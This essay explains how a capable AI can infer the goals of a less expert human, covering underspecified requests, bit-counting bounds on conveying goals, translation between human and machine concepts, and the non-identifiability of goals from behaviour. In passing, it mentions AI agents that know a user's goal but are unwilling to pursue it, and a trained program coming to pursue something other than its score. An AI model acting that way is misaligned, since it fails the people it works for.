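# How a capable AI can learn what a less expert human wants

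## A capable assistant that does not know what its user wants

People often give a task to someone who knows far more about it than they do, such as a doctor or an accountant, and they increasingly give such tasks to AI systems. The helper needs to be skilled at the task and also to find out what this particular person wants. A non-expert may be unable to say what they want, demonstrate it, or recognise it in the finished work. *Goal information* is whatever narrows down which outcomes the person would count as success. *Goal elicitation* is any process by which an AI gets this information from a human.

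John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want), described the human version of the problem in a comment under Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). A business owner who knows no contract law is putting together a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The owner has a rough, intuitive idea of what the deal is for. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually get a much better contract than this pair would. He wrote that people have been in this position for centuries, and he didn't think they had found a good solution in practice.

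Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had said that so little effort had gone into the AI version that nobody knew whether it was easy or very hard. Wentworth answered that there is already plenty of evidence about very similar problems, and the lawyer was one of his examples. He added a product designer who can't code and has to work through an engineer, and a well-meaning mortgage salesman whose customer understands her own life but not mortgages. He had seen both first hand, but this is one man's experience, with no measurement of how much harm the missing knowledge did, and owners do get serviceable contracts from lawyers every day. The salesman is still a useful case because he means well, so greed doesn't explain whatever goes wrong between him and his customer.

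Rohin Shah, another researcher in the same thread, suggested that the owner might learn enough law in a year of study, but conceded that this is impractical in real life. Wentworth's essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* helps explain why. A designer can use a handle to show that a door should be pulled and a flat plate to show that it should be pushed, because there is so little to communicate about a door. Contract law would fill a book even in summary, so people pay lawyers to deal with it for them. An AI that knows the law can take the lawyer's place, but it starts out knowing no more about the owner than the lawyer did.

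### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the owner is a baker who asks for a supply contract with a mill. The lawyer's draft includes a clause that lets the mill raise its prices whenever grain gets more expensive. The baker has promised fixed prices to the cafés she supplies, so the clause could ruin her. The lawyer may not have known about the cafés. He may have known but used his standard form because it was less work. Or he may have known and tried to draft a price cap, but made a mistake. The baker gets the same draft in all three cases, and she may not notice the clause.

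The best way to tell these failures apart, though, is by their remedies. Telling the lawyer about the cafés fixes the draft only if the lawyer didn't know the goal. A lazy lawyer needs supervision or a different fee, and an incompetent one needs training. Likewise, an AI may not know the goal, may know it but not pursue it, or may be unable to achieve it.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide the problem slightly differently, into three steps. They use the economists' terms *principal*, for whoever delegates a task, and *agent*, for whoever carries it out. The principal has to work out what she wants and convey it to the agent, who then has to turn it into action. An AI may therefore lack the goal because the human conveyed it badly or because she never worked it out. Failures at the last step include both an agent that is unwilling to act on the goal and one that is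 unable to.

They also warn that the steps don't separate cleanly in practice, and one of their examples shows this. Ted builds a program to screen résumés. He wants it free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program picks up race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased hiring decisions. Ted knew what he wanted, at least in outline. But he gave the program only a dataset with the race column missing, which didn't specify that decisions should be unbiased, and the program had no other way to learn the rest of what he intended.

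Economists have mostly studied agents who know what the principal wants but have different goals. In their standard theory, the principal can't fully observe what the agent does and must decide which rewards and penalties to write into the agreement. None of this helps the baker if her lawyer is merely uninformed. A bonus would give him a reason to serve her, but no information about the cafés. Even if developers built an AI that was entirely willing to help and good at every task, it could still know as little about what its user wants as the lawyer does at the start of the first meeting.

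The goal here is that of the person who sets the task. Korinek and Balwit call this *direct alignment* and distinguish it from *social alignment*, which covers everyone the system affects. For example, a contract can be exactly what the baker wanted and still bankrupt the mill.

### Narrowly superhuman models and fuzzy tasks

Cotra calls a model *narrowly superhuman* if it is better at some particular task than some relevant group of people, or could be with the right training. Her example was GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, which had absorbed so much about symptoms and remedies that it seemed able to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it improvised in the style of whichever internet user the prompt suggested. Cotra described this situation as only just possible in 2021, but GPT-3 is now several generations old, and models that beat some group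 of people at some task are common.

Her other term is the *fuzzy task*, a task for which nobody can write down an adequate training signal. A training signal is a score that a program can compute by itself and that training can then increase. Go isn't fuzzy, because the rules determine who won and a program can play against itself and count its wins. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably plays moves that the best human players couldn't reliably recognise as good, so it knows vastly more about the task than its users do, but they have nothing more to tell it about the goal. Cotra adds the reservation that, at a certain scale, a program might come to pursue something other than the score. The program would then be failing to pursue a goal that the score states correctly.

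Some tasks are fuzzier than others. Cotra guesses that self-driving cars mostly fall on the Go side, because simple measurements (the distance to other cars, the position in the lane, how smoothly the car accelerates) probably suffice to train good driving. Health advice has no such measurements, so the natural substitute is people, who can demonstrate good advice or rate the model's. But if the model could give better advice than those people can demonstrate, or even recognise, it isn't obvious how their demonstrations and ratings would train it to do so.

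One reader of the post worried that the problem would turn out too easy, because *fine-tuning* a model on expert medical advice would be enough to get such advice from it. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Another reader, who reviewed the post about twenty months later, thought medical advice was too uncontroversial a test, because people hardly disagree about the standards for judging it but disagree a good deal about what it would mean for an AI to do good things.

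Both objections have some merit, and they show that "fuzzy" tasks differ in how much of the standard people share. With health advice, people share most of the standard, and the hard part is checking the advice against it. They don't share all of it, because two patients with the same illness may weigh side effects quite differently. With a piece of writing, much of the standard depends on the person who asked for it. Fine-tuning a model on the thousand best retirement speeches would teach it a lot about the form, but it would still need to learn about the man who is retiring.

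### Describing what someone wants

Suppose a woman types "Write a speech for my father's retirement party." This is an *underspecified request*, meaning that several materially different results would satisfy its wording. The speech could be funny or solemn. It could include or leave out the story of the year the firm nearly went under, which half the guests remember with pride and the other half would rather forget. She hasn't said what she wants, and she may not have considered some of these choices.

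Contracts have the same gap, as John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) points out. The parties to a deal can't foresee everything that may happen to it, just as people who give goals to an AI can't list in advance everything that will matter. If someone hires a music hall for a concert, the hall burns down first, and the contract has no clause about fire, a judge may supply the missing term. An AI working on an underspecified request also supplies missing terms all the time, usually without telling anyone.

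Before the daughter says more, an AI can assign probabilities to the things she might want. For example, she probably wants the speech to be warm, a bit funny and fairly short, because most people would. These starting probabilities are the AI's *prior*, and everything she says or does afterwards is evidence that should shift them. A good prior saves her a lot of explaining, but it also pulls the speech towards what people usually want, so the AI may include jokes even if her father hates them.

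Researchers often state such problems exactly by writing a person's wishes as a *utility function*, a rule *u* that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. If the daughter prefers speech A to speech B, then *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B). Developers call such a rule a *reward function* when they train an agent to maximise it.

As Korinek and Balwit note, preferences fit a utility function only if they meet certain technical conditions. For instance, the person must be able to compare any two outcomes, and mustn't prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. Even some clear rankings don't fit. An owner might always take the safer contract, however slight the difference, and compare prices only when contracts are equally safe. If safety and price can both vary continuously, no way of giving each contract a single number can reproduce her ranking. Real people also have several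 aims whose weights shift with the circumstances, and their behaviour may not match any utility function. Much of the formal work on goal elicitation assumes one anyway, because it is hard to calculate much without one.

Experiments often also simplify the human by replacing the daughter with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person, usually with the full goal written in its prompt. Researchers can then run thousands of conversations and compare each result with a known goal. But the daughter, unlike this simulated user, may not know her full goal at the start.

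### What greater capability changes

A more capable AI is better at guessing what people mean. It knows more about what people in various situations tend to want, and it infers more from small hints. If the daughter mentions that her father left the firm's last party early, a strong model may gather that he won't enjoy ten minutes at the centre of attention. One could therefore expect the problem to shrink by itself as models improve.

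A more capable AI makes more of the decisions. An assistant that can only order furniture from a catalogue relies on choices that people have already made. Designers settled on shapes that people can sit on, and the shop's website lists size, colour and price because buyers care about those. An assistant that designs and builds the furniture makes all of these choices itself, and nobody has listed which ones are worth checking with the customer. AI is starting to make more of the decisions in contracts too. Since at least 2024, chatbots have been able to write a passable first draft of a merger agreement from a prompt, and every clause in such a draft involves a choice that the client may never have considered.

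Korinek and Balwit point out that delegation helps only if the agent has enough discretion to use its better knowledge, so users can't simply take that discretion away. They add that the same discretion causes trouble when the agent's goals don't match the user's, and they expect this trouble to grow as people delegate more often, with more at stake and less ability to oversee the work.

Neither argument establishes which effect is larger. In an invented example, a weak assistant decides 20 points of a contract by itself and misjudges the owner's wishes on 10 percent of them, so it makes two mistakes on average. A stronger assistant misjudges only 2 percent but decides 200 points, so it makes four. Those four are also harder to find, because they are scattered through a long document that the owner can't understand. The stronger assistant might do better than this if it could tell which points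 matter and raise only those with her, but it would need some idea of where it doesn't know her wishes.

### How goal information can reach the AI

An AI can infer a person's goal from her words and behaviour, as we infer that a pedestrian who walks straight up to a crosswalk wants to cross. It can also ask the person what she wants. While it is still unsure, it can act in ways that would be acceptable under several possible goals or that she can undo, and treat her reaction as further evidence. Developers can also train a model on people's judgments of finished work. *Sandwiching* experiments test how well non-experts can get good work out of a model that is more capable than they are, with experts only grading the result. Another option is to train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope for *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which the model ends up doing better than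 the supervisor did. These methods require different things from the people involved. The baker can't tell whether a price adjustment clause is sound, but she can answer a question about her cafés if someone thinks to ask it.

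## How much the human has to convey, and in whose terms

The baker could tell an AI about her cafés in a sentence, but it is harder to say how much else she would have to tell it. One way to measure it, using information theory (the mathematics of messages), is to treat her goal as a message to the AI and ask how short that message can be.

### A letter with forty choices

Suppose she asks for a letter to the mill about the price clause, and 40 yes-or-no choices in it matter to her, such as whether to mention the cafés or hint that she is talking to another mill. Suppose also that the choices are independent, so her answer to one gives no clue about the others. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the AI has no idea what she wants, she has to convey one bit for each choice. The total of 40 bits is enough to pick out one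 letter from 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

An AI with a decent prior lacks less than that. If it gave an answer the probability *p*, then learning that this answer is correct carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so surprising answers carry more. *Entropy* is the average over all the possible answers:

H = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(1/*p*ᵢ)

Suppose the AI guesses each choice correctly 90 percent of the time. When the baker confirms a guess, the AI gains 0.15 bits, and when she corrects one, it gains 3.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per choice, which makes 18.8 bits for the letter.

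| Guesses correct | Bits still missing | Wrong choices on average | Chance that all 40 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 90% | 18.8 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 99% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 67% |

An AI that gets each choice in a letter right nine times out of ten almost never writes exactly the letter the user wants. Even at 99 percent, a third of its letters contain a mistake.

Most of the missing information is about exceptions. At 99 percent accuracy, corrections account for 82 percent of the remaining 3.2 bits, although the AI rarely needs one. The baker's message is therefore mainly a list of what the AI would have guessed wrong, and these are the points peculiar to her. An AI can learn from other people's letters that small firms usually write politely to their suppliers, but not that this baker has promised her cafés fixed prices.

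The averages also assume that the AI's confidence is justified in her case. Suppose it expects to be right 90 percent of the time, but she differs from its guesses on 15 of the 40 choices. Her letter then needs about 54 bits in the code that is shortest for customers in general, more than the 40 she would need with no prior. With a 99 percent prior, it would need about 100. Such a code uses longer messages for less common requests, so a better prior can help most users while making the AI harder for a few to correct.

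All this assumes that she knows the 40 choices exist and can see how the AI settled them. A non-expert often can't, and she may not yet have a preference about some of them.

### What one answer can carry

A yes-or-no answer can only divide the remaining possible goals into two groups. After *n* answers there are at most 2ⁿ different sequences of replies, so the AI can't tell more than 2ⁿ goals apart. The same limit applies when someone picks the better of two drafts, because that choice also has two possible replies.

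The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys at most one bit, and many answers convey much less. If the AI asks about a single choice that it already guesses correctly 90 percent of the time, it learns 0.47 bits on average. If it asks whether six such guesses are all correct, it learns almost a full bit, because the chance of a yes is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. Which question is worth asking also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Unreliable answers convey less information. An evenly balanced question yields 0.53 bits if the person gets it wrong one time in ten, and none if they don't understand it and answer at random.

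She could type far more than two sentences, so a sentence can carry many bits. Ten words, each drawn from a thousand equally likely ones, would carry about 100 bits. Real sentences carry less because their words are partly predictable, and much of the information they do carry has no bearing on the letter. But suppose she writes, "I've known the miller since school, and I need him more than he needs me." That bears on the tone, whether to mention another mill and how hard to press for a reply. In a real letter these choices are correlated, so their joint entropy is lower than the sum of their separate entropies. One remark can therefore settle several of them, but only if the AI already knows how people write to an old friend they depend on.

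The message can also be shorter if the human tolerates near misses, because one message can then serve for a whole group of similar goals. Specifying a number between 0 and 1 to within a tolerance ε (epsilon) takes roughly log₂(1/ε) bits, so halving the tolerance adds only one bit. In the letter, if the AI guesses right 90 percent of the time and the baker would accept two wrong choices on average, the theoretical minimum falls from 18.8 bits to about 7.3. If she would accept four, it falls to zero, because the AI's unaided guess is already that good. This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equal, though the baker could live with the wrong greeting and might lose the bakery over a wrong sentence about prices.

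### A lower bound on agreement

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied a much more general version of this counting problem in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), asking how much communication a group of people and AIs needs before they agree on what is good. Nayebi revised the work for publication as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

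The model has *N* agents, some human and some artificial, and *M* tasks. Each task has a finite number *D* of possible states of the world and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different priors and different private knowledge. They exchange messages and use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities on what they learn. They agree when, on every task, any two agents' expectations of the score differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of failure they accept.

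Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, and don't try to mislead each other, and that their messages arrive intact. He argues that if agreement takes a lot of communication even under these conditions, it can only be harder for real people and machines.

He proves that in the worst case any method of communication needs on the order of

*M N*² log(1/ε)

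bits at least. That is, the cost grows at least in proportion to this expression, up to a constant factor. The logarithm has the same source as before: two agents who must match on a number to within ε have about 1/ε distinguishable values to choose from. The factor *M* appears because the tasks can be unrelated, so that nothing said about one helps with another. The *N*² comes from the number of pairs, *N*(*N* − 1)/2. In the 2025 proof, Nayebi adds up the cost for every pair as if no message could serve two of them. But agents in his model broadcast their messages, so one announcement might serve several pairs, and *N*² may overstate the cost.

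For one baker and one AI, the number of agents hardly matters. With a single objective and a tolerance of one in a thousand, log₂(1/ε) is about 10 bits, which is easy to convey. The bound becomes prohibitive when *M*, the number of objectives, is huge. Nayebi's extreme case is a separate objective for every state of the world. If the baker had an unrelated opinion about each of the 1.1 trillion possible letters, she could never convey them all, but in the example her wishes come down to 40 choices. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. That follows if human values are as numerous and unrelated as the worst case requires, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they are.

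Nayebi proves that some objectives and priors make agreement require this much communication, but he constructs them for the purpose, so it doesn't follow that ordinary requests require as much. His summary for general readers, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, is fairly hopeful. He expects many uses of AI to involve only a few values, and gives the example of a coding agent, which has to write complete, documented, working code but doesn't have to solve morality. He also thinks the number of values matters more than the number of agents, because people mostly care whether AIs agree with them and much less whether the AIs agree with each other.

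Nayebi gives further bounds that depend on *D*. For one class of methods, in which the agents first construct a common prior and each bit shifts the probabilities only by a limited factor, the number of bits they must exchange also grows with *D* times the distance between their priors. He also shows that rare events are the obstacle for agents with limited computing power who learn about each other by sampling cases. If the baker's and the AI's expectations differ only over something that happens in one delivery in a million, the AI may have to sample around a million cases before it finds the difference. The result covers only sampling, not the possibility that the baker thinks of the difference and mentions it.

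For two agents with one task and a very loose tolerance of one half, he calculates an upper limit of far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That limit applies to one particular procedure, when the agents must also be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners. A better procedure might be far quicker.

His criterion is also a poor match for the baker's problem, because it counts agreement as success whether the AI comes round to her view or she comes round to the AI's. A persuasive expert could easily get a non-expert to agree with it.

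### When the two sides draw different distinctions

In Nayebi's model, everyone scores the same set of states. Nixon's 2026 preprint, *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, describes agents that can't all draw the same distinctions. Two agents face the same events, but the one with less memory lumps together histories that the other keeps apart. In one small simulated world, an agent with 16 memory states can distinguish 781 classes of history, while an agent with a single state can distinguish only 289.

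If the larger agent wants the smaller one to act as it intends, it has to say which of the histories the smaller one lumps together has occurred. Nixon's formula gives the required rate as log₂|Q_A| − log₂|Q_B|, where |Q_A| and |Q_B| are the numbers of classes that the larger and the smaller agent can distinguish. Here that is about 1.4 bits per step. The rate depends on these counts because *R* bits give the sender only 2ᴿ different messages. If one of the receiver's classes contains more than 2ᴿ of the sender's classes, at least two of those must share a message, and the receiver will sometimes confuse them.

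Nixon is unusually explicit about the standing of each claim:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Below a certain rate, some error is unavoidable | Proved, if such an overfull class actually comes up; the formula above also assumes that all classes come up equally often |
| Above that rate, errors can shrink exponentially | Proved for one-way messages when each step is independent of the last |
| The same benchmark holds in the long run when steps depend on earlier ones | Argued, with a full proof still open |
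| The cost of aligning real AI systems follows the same pattern | Qualitative; nobody can yet count the classes for a real model or a real person |

The simulations fit the theory reasonably well. In the small world above, errors dropped sharply near 1.4 bits per step. Nixon ran the simulations on eight toy environments with at most 257 states, and no people took part. When the agents' behavior was more structured than random, the theoretical rate fell to as little as a nineteenth of what the counting formula gives, so even in toy worlds the formula can greatly overestimate how much the human has to convey.

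The larger difficulty is that Nixon's theorem covers messages from the AI to the human, but he applies its threshold to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and so send information the other way. He is right that each of their comparisons carries at most one bit, but the theorem doesn't set a minimum number of comparisons. It also assumes that the AI can distinguish everything the human can, which would mean the AI already knew about the cafés. Nixon leaves open the case in which each side observes something the other doesn't, which is the baker's situation. His model fits better when the AI has to explain its draft to her, because the draft depends on legal distinctions she has never made.

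### Translating between human and machine concepts

A person can know exactly what she wants and need very few bits to say it, yet still fail to convey it because the machine works in other terms. Wentworth's *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* retells a story from the design writer Don Norman, whose fridge had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "refrigerator". Norman wanted to set a temperature for each compartment. Those two numbers would have fully expressed his goal, but he had no way to enter them because the fridge had only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each control changed both temperatures.

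Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment as Translation*, treats translating what people want into the terms software uses as the central problem of alignment. He imagines that computing power and data become so cheap that software can predict the physical world almost perfectly from its smallest parts. Such software would predict the air vibrations when someone says "cat", and the cells and molecules of the animal on the sofa, without needing the idea that the sound refers to the animal. People want things like cats and oak trees, so someone would still have to do the translation. Programmers now do this themselves, which Wentworth compares to translating English into Korean by hand.

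Wentworth thinks the obvious alternative, showing the machine examples and letting it infer the rest, is unlikely to succeed because any set of examples fits many rules. If the baker supplies three old letters that she liked, the rule could be that a letter should be polite, fit on one page, or be addressed to a man. The learning algorithm has to favor some of these rules over others, and that preference is itself a specification of what she meant by her examples. Someone has to get that specification right, in the machine's terms, before the machine can learn what she wants from the letters.

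Wentworth's analogy is a person who points at a tree and says "tree" to Korean speakers who don't know they are supposed to be learning a language. If they understood the instruction "please learn this language", they could learn the rest from examples, but the instruction is in English. Wentworth calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the AI could take over the translating only after someone had correctly translated the request to translate. Paying the Korean speakers for correct translations wouldn't solve it either, because someone has to check which translations are correct.

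One commenter asked why an AI would think in terms of tiny physical parts, when it would probably form concepts at many levels, much as people do. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited computing power often will, but said this helps only to the extent that the AI's concepts resemble human ones. He saw no reason to expect that unless the structure of the world leads AIs and people to the same concepts. His argument therefore depends on which concepts AI systems learn in practice.

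In another exchange under the essay, about approximate translations, a reader suggested using an AI that gets about 95 percent of the problems right to help build a better one, and so on. Wentworth replied that two requests can look nearly identical and still differ where it matters. For example, a user could ask an AI what *it* would say to convey something, or what the *user* should say to convey it. The answers would usually be much the same, so the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. He also expected most of the economic value to lie in the last few percent of problems, mainly because of his experience with attempts to automate things in industry. The reader shared that intuition but hoped that repeated improvement would reach those problems too.

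### Whether language models already have the concepts

Since then the standard reply to Wentworth has been that language models pick up human concepts from human writing. An early version is the essay *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer*. The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is what its goal literally requires. The essay takes GPT-3 and its predecessors as a strong sign that such disasters are not particularly hard to avoid, since a system trained on text also acquires a model of human psychology and intentions. Applied to Wentworth's analogy, the reply is that the Korean speakers have already read most of what anyone ever wrote in English.

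This reply has held up well for everyday concepts. Wentworth's programmer had to build "oak tree" out of code, but anyone can now type the words to a chatbot and get a sensible answer. At least for ordinary use, the request to translate has not been the impossible first step it was in his analogy.

But a model can have a concept without acting on it. GPT-3 did this when it improvised health advice, because it had been trained only to continue text. A model's behavior in ordinary use is also weak evidence of how it will behave in unusual cases. A model that has learned what a good letter is will give the same answers as one that has learned what people tend to *call* a good letter, as long as people judge letters correctly. Their answers differ when people are mistaken, which happens more often with non-experts.

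In late 2025 a commenter under *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* put the reply in terms of bits. The commenter suggested that human values might be complicated but almost entirely deducible from the text used in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers would then only have to supply a short pointer to what the model has already learned. Nayebi objected that a pointer is an index into a large space of possibilities, and that the system must resolve the same ambiguity somewhere, so his bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter accepted this but answered that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, and that 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) amount to about 10¹⁵ bits. That estimate allows about 33 bits per token, which is generous, but the argument would work equally well with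 a far smaller number.

Both can be right, because Nayebi counts the whole message, while a user has to supply only the part that training hasn't. If pretraining provides the concepts and a good prior, the baker has to supply only the 3 or 19 bits that concern her and her mill. But neither offered a measurement of how much pretraining does provide, and the public text that supplies the other bits doesn't include her promise to the cafés.

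The reply is weaker for concepts that people don't have. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* separates two problems that discussions of alignment often treat as one. The first is that a system may understand human goals less well than people do, which the essay expects general progress in AI to mostly solve. The second, harder problem is expressing human goals in the concepts of a system that understands the world better than people do. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the extreme case, in which a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit in the system. Even an instruction to do what the user means would then fail, because the system couldn't represent what she means. The essay assumes this case for the sake of argument, and the passage describing it gives no evidence that real systems are like that.

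People can misunderstand each other badly even in a shared language. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth recalls a designer who asked an engineer to put one element at the top of a web page and leave everything else where it was. They argued for half an hour because the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down, so the new element pushed everything else down for only one of them. They at least noticed that something was wrong, which the baker and her AI might not. To her a fixed price is one that doesn't change, but in a contract a "fixed" price can come with a clause for adjusting it. An AI that has read enough contracts and ordinary English knows both meanings, but it still has to find out which one she meant.

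## Inferring the goal from what a fallible human says and does

An AI has to infer the baker's goals from evidence, because she will never write out her utility function. The evidence includes which draft she prefers, which sentences she crosses out, and how she chooses to word a request. The AI can learn from it only by assuming something about how her goals lead to what she says and does. This is difficult with a non-expert, because she often chooses things that serve her goals badly.

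The standard method for inferring a goal from behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the reward function that best explains what a person does. An AI could simply copy the behaviour, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) lists reasons to prefer the reward function. It is usually much shorter to describe, it applies in situations where the person has never acted, and an agent that has it can do better than the person did.

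### One choice between two programs

Suppose a user asks for a program to sort her photos. She wants either speed or clarity, meaning code that she can read and change later. The AI shows her program A, which is faster, and program B, which is clearer, and she picks A. To work out what this says about her goal, the AI can use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | choice) ∝ P(choice | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The AI calculates the right-hand side for each goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. P(goal) is its prior. P(choice | goal) comes from an *error model*, an assumption about how a human's words and choices depart from what would best serve her goal. The usual one is

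P(choice | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility of the choice)

Under this model, a person is more likely to choose better options but may always choose a worse one. The number β (beta) measures how reliable she is. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost never picks the worse option. Researchers call such a person *noisily rational*.

Suppose β is 1 and the program that fits her goal has a utility 2 higher than the other. A user who wants speed then picks A with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and a user who wants clarity picks it with probability 0.12. If the AI starts with even odds and she picks A, it then gives "speed" a probability of 0.88. If she also picks the faster program from a second pair, that probability rises to 0.98. If the AI's prior were instead 90 percent for clarity, her first choice would raise the probability of "speed" to only 0.45.

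Now suppose she can't tell which program is faster or clearer, and picks at random. She picks A half the time whatever her goal is, so an AI that knows she is guessing learns nothing and keeps the probability of each goal at 0.5. An AI that doesn't know she is guessing still raises the probability to 0.88 for whichever goal her pick happens to favour.

The problem is worse if she is wrong about which program is faster. She wants speed but picks B because its code is shorter and she thinks that makes it faster. The AI then assigns a probability of 0.88 to her wanting clarity. If she misreads the next pair in the same way, that probability rises to 0.98. The usual error model assumes that mistakes are independent and average out over many choices, but a false belief can cause the same mistake each time.

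The AI can allow for such mix-ups. If it thinks that 30 percent of users confuse the two programs, a user who wants speed picks A with probability 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.65, and seeing A chosen makes the AI only 65 percent confident that the user wants speed. If it thinks that 50 percent confuse them, the choice carries no information, and above 50 percent the AI should take a choice of A as evidence that the user wants clarity.

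### Doing better than the person it learns from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how much of this difficulty would remain if an AI had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI would only have to find some reasonable approximation to what she wants. He calls this the *easy goal inference problem*, but he thinks that even this version is wide open.

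With such a table for the baker, an AI could write exactly the letter that she would write to the mill, in her style and with her misunderstanding of "fixed price". Its predictions are already perfect, so greater accuracy can't improve the letter. To write a better one, it has to know where to depart from the table. Suppose she never mentions delivery dates. Adding them would improve the letter if she forgot them, but spoil it if she left them out because she feels that a written deadline would insult the miller.

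The error model therefore determines what the AI keeps and what it corrects, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair". He sees two obstacles to getting a good one. First, human decisions come from a tangle of processes shaped by evolution, not from rational planning with some noise added. A principled answer to what the brain optimises might well be "reproductive success", which nobody means by a person's goals. Second, developers can't train an error model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because two models may predict the baker's letters equally well when only one classifies the missing dates as a mistake.

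### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

Christiano's argument is informal, but Mindermann and Armstrong proved something close to it. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which is everything that leads from her wants to her actions, including biases and bad habits. Together these produce her *policy* π, which is what she does in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. The AI is given all of π and has to recover *p* and *R*, which is rather like recovering two numbers from their product.

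As a small case, take a user who always picks the faster of any two programs. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI serving that goal would write |
|---|---|---|
| Fast programs | Picks what serves her goal best | The fastest program |
| Slow programs | Picks what serves her goal worst | The slowest program |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed habit of picking the faster one | Anything |
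| To do whatever she in fact does | Picks what serves her goal best | Whatever she would have picked |

Offering her another thousand pairs won't distinguish between them, because all four make the same prediction about every pair. The better-known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For example, doubling every number in a reward function changes nothing that matters, and observers can resolve some of the others by watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. This ambiguity is more serious because, whatever the AI does, its shortfall under some goal it can't rule out is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

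The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, since "she wants slow programs and always picks wrongly" sounds contrived. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
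2. The habit explanation consists of that description plus a reward of zero everywhere. The fourth explanation consists of the description plus a rule that gives a reward of 1 for doing what it lists. Both are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Any sensible explanation has an opposite, with the reward function reversed and a planner that reverses it back. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't tell a goal from its opposite.

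These steps hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could contrive a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation in advance.

The paper also argues, but does not prove, that the sensible explanation of a real person's behavior is longer than the silly ones. The photo user makes no mistakes, so "she wants fast programs" is about as short as any other explanation. A real person has many biases, and the sensible explanation has to include the size of each. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Explaining this as a bias requires stating the size of the effect for each good, while the habit explanation just lists what people paid.

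So the AI needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call *normative assumptions*, about the person's goals or her way of choosing, that nobody can deduce from observing her. Suppose the photo user picks the slower program whenever its maker calls it "professional". Her choices fit both the explanation that she wants professional software and the explanation that the label misleads her, so someone has to decide whether such labels count as misleading. Mindermann and Armstrong connect this with David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

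Asking the person which of her choices were mistakes helps the AI infer her goal, but leaves some uncertainty. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. People's answers to questions about their own values can even change with the order of the questions.

### How much an AI has to assume

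The theorem rules out inference with no normative assumptions. It doesn't show that we need many assumptions or controversial ones, and the paper expresses hope that a few will be enough if there is enough data.

Christiano concedes that a simple model of human error can be enough for narrow tasks in which people behave more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another. An observer who assumes that drivers mostly head towards their destinations will nearly always be right. Christiano doubts that the approach extends to designing a city or running a company, because the consequences of those decisions spread too widely.

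But whether a task is narrow in this sense depends on who is doing it. Choosing between two price clauses is simple for a contract lawyer, and the usual error model might describe the lawyer's choices quite well, but it would describe the baker's badly. An AI can sometimes narrow the task for a less expert person. If it shows the running time next to each program, the photo user can hardly mistake which is faster, and her choice becomes good evidence again. This works for qualities that can be stated in a number or a sentence. For the price clauses, the AI could show what the baker would pay under each in a year of high grain prices, though someone would first have to think of considering such a year.

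Another objection is that people infer one another's goals every day, apparently without trouble. Mindermann and Armstrong answer that their theorem applies to people too, so people must be using shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. That answer is fair, and it shows that adequate assumptions exist. People start using them early. According to *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), even 18-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans they have just seen fail.

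### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

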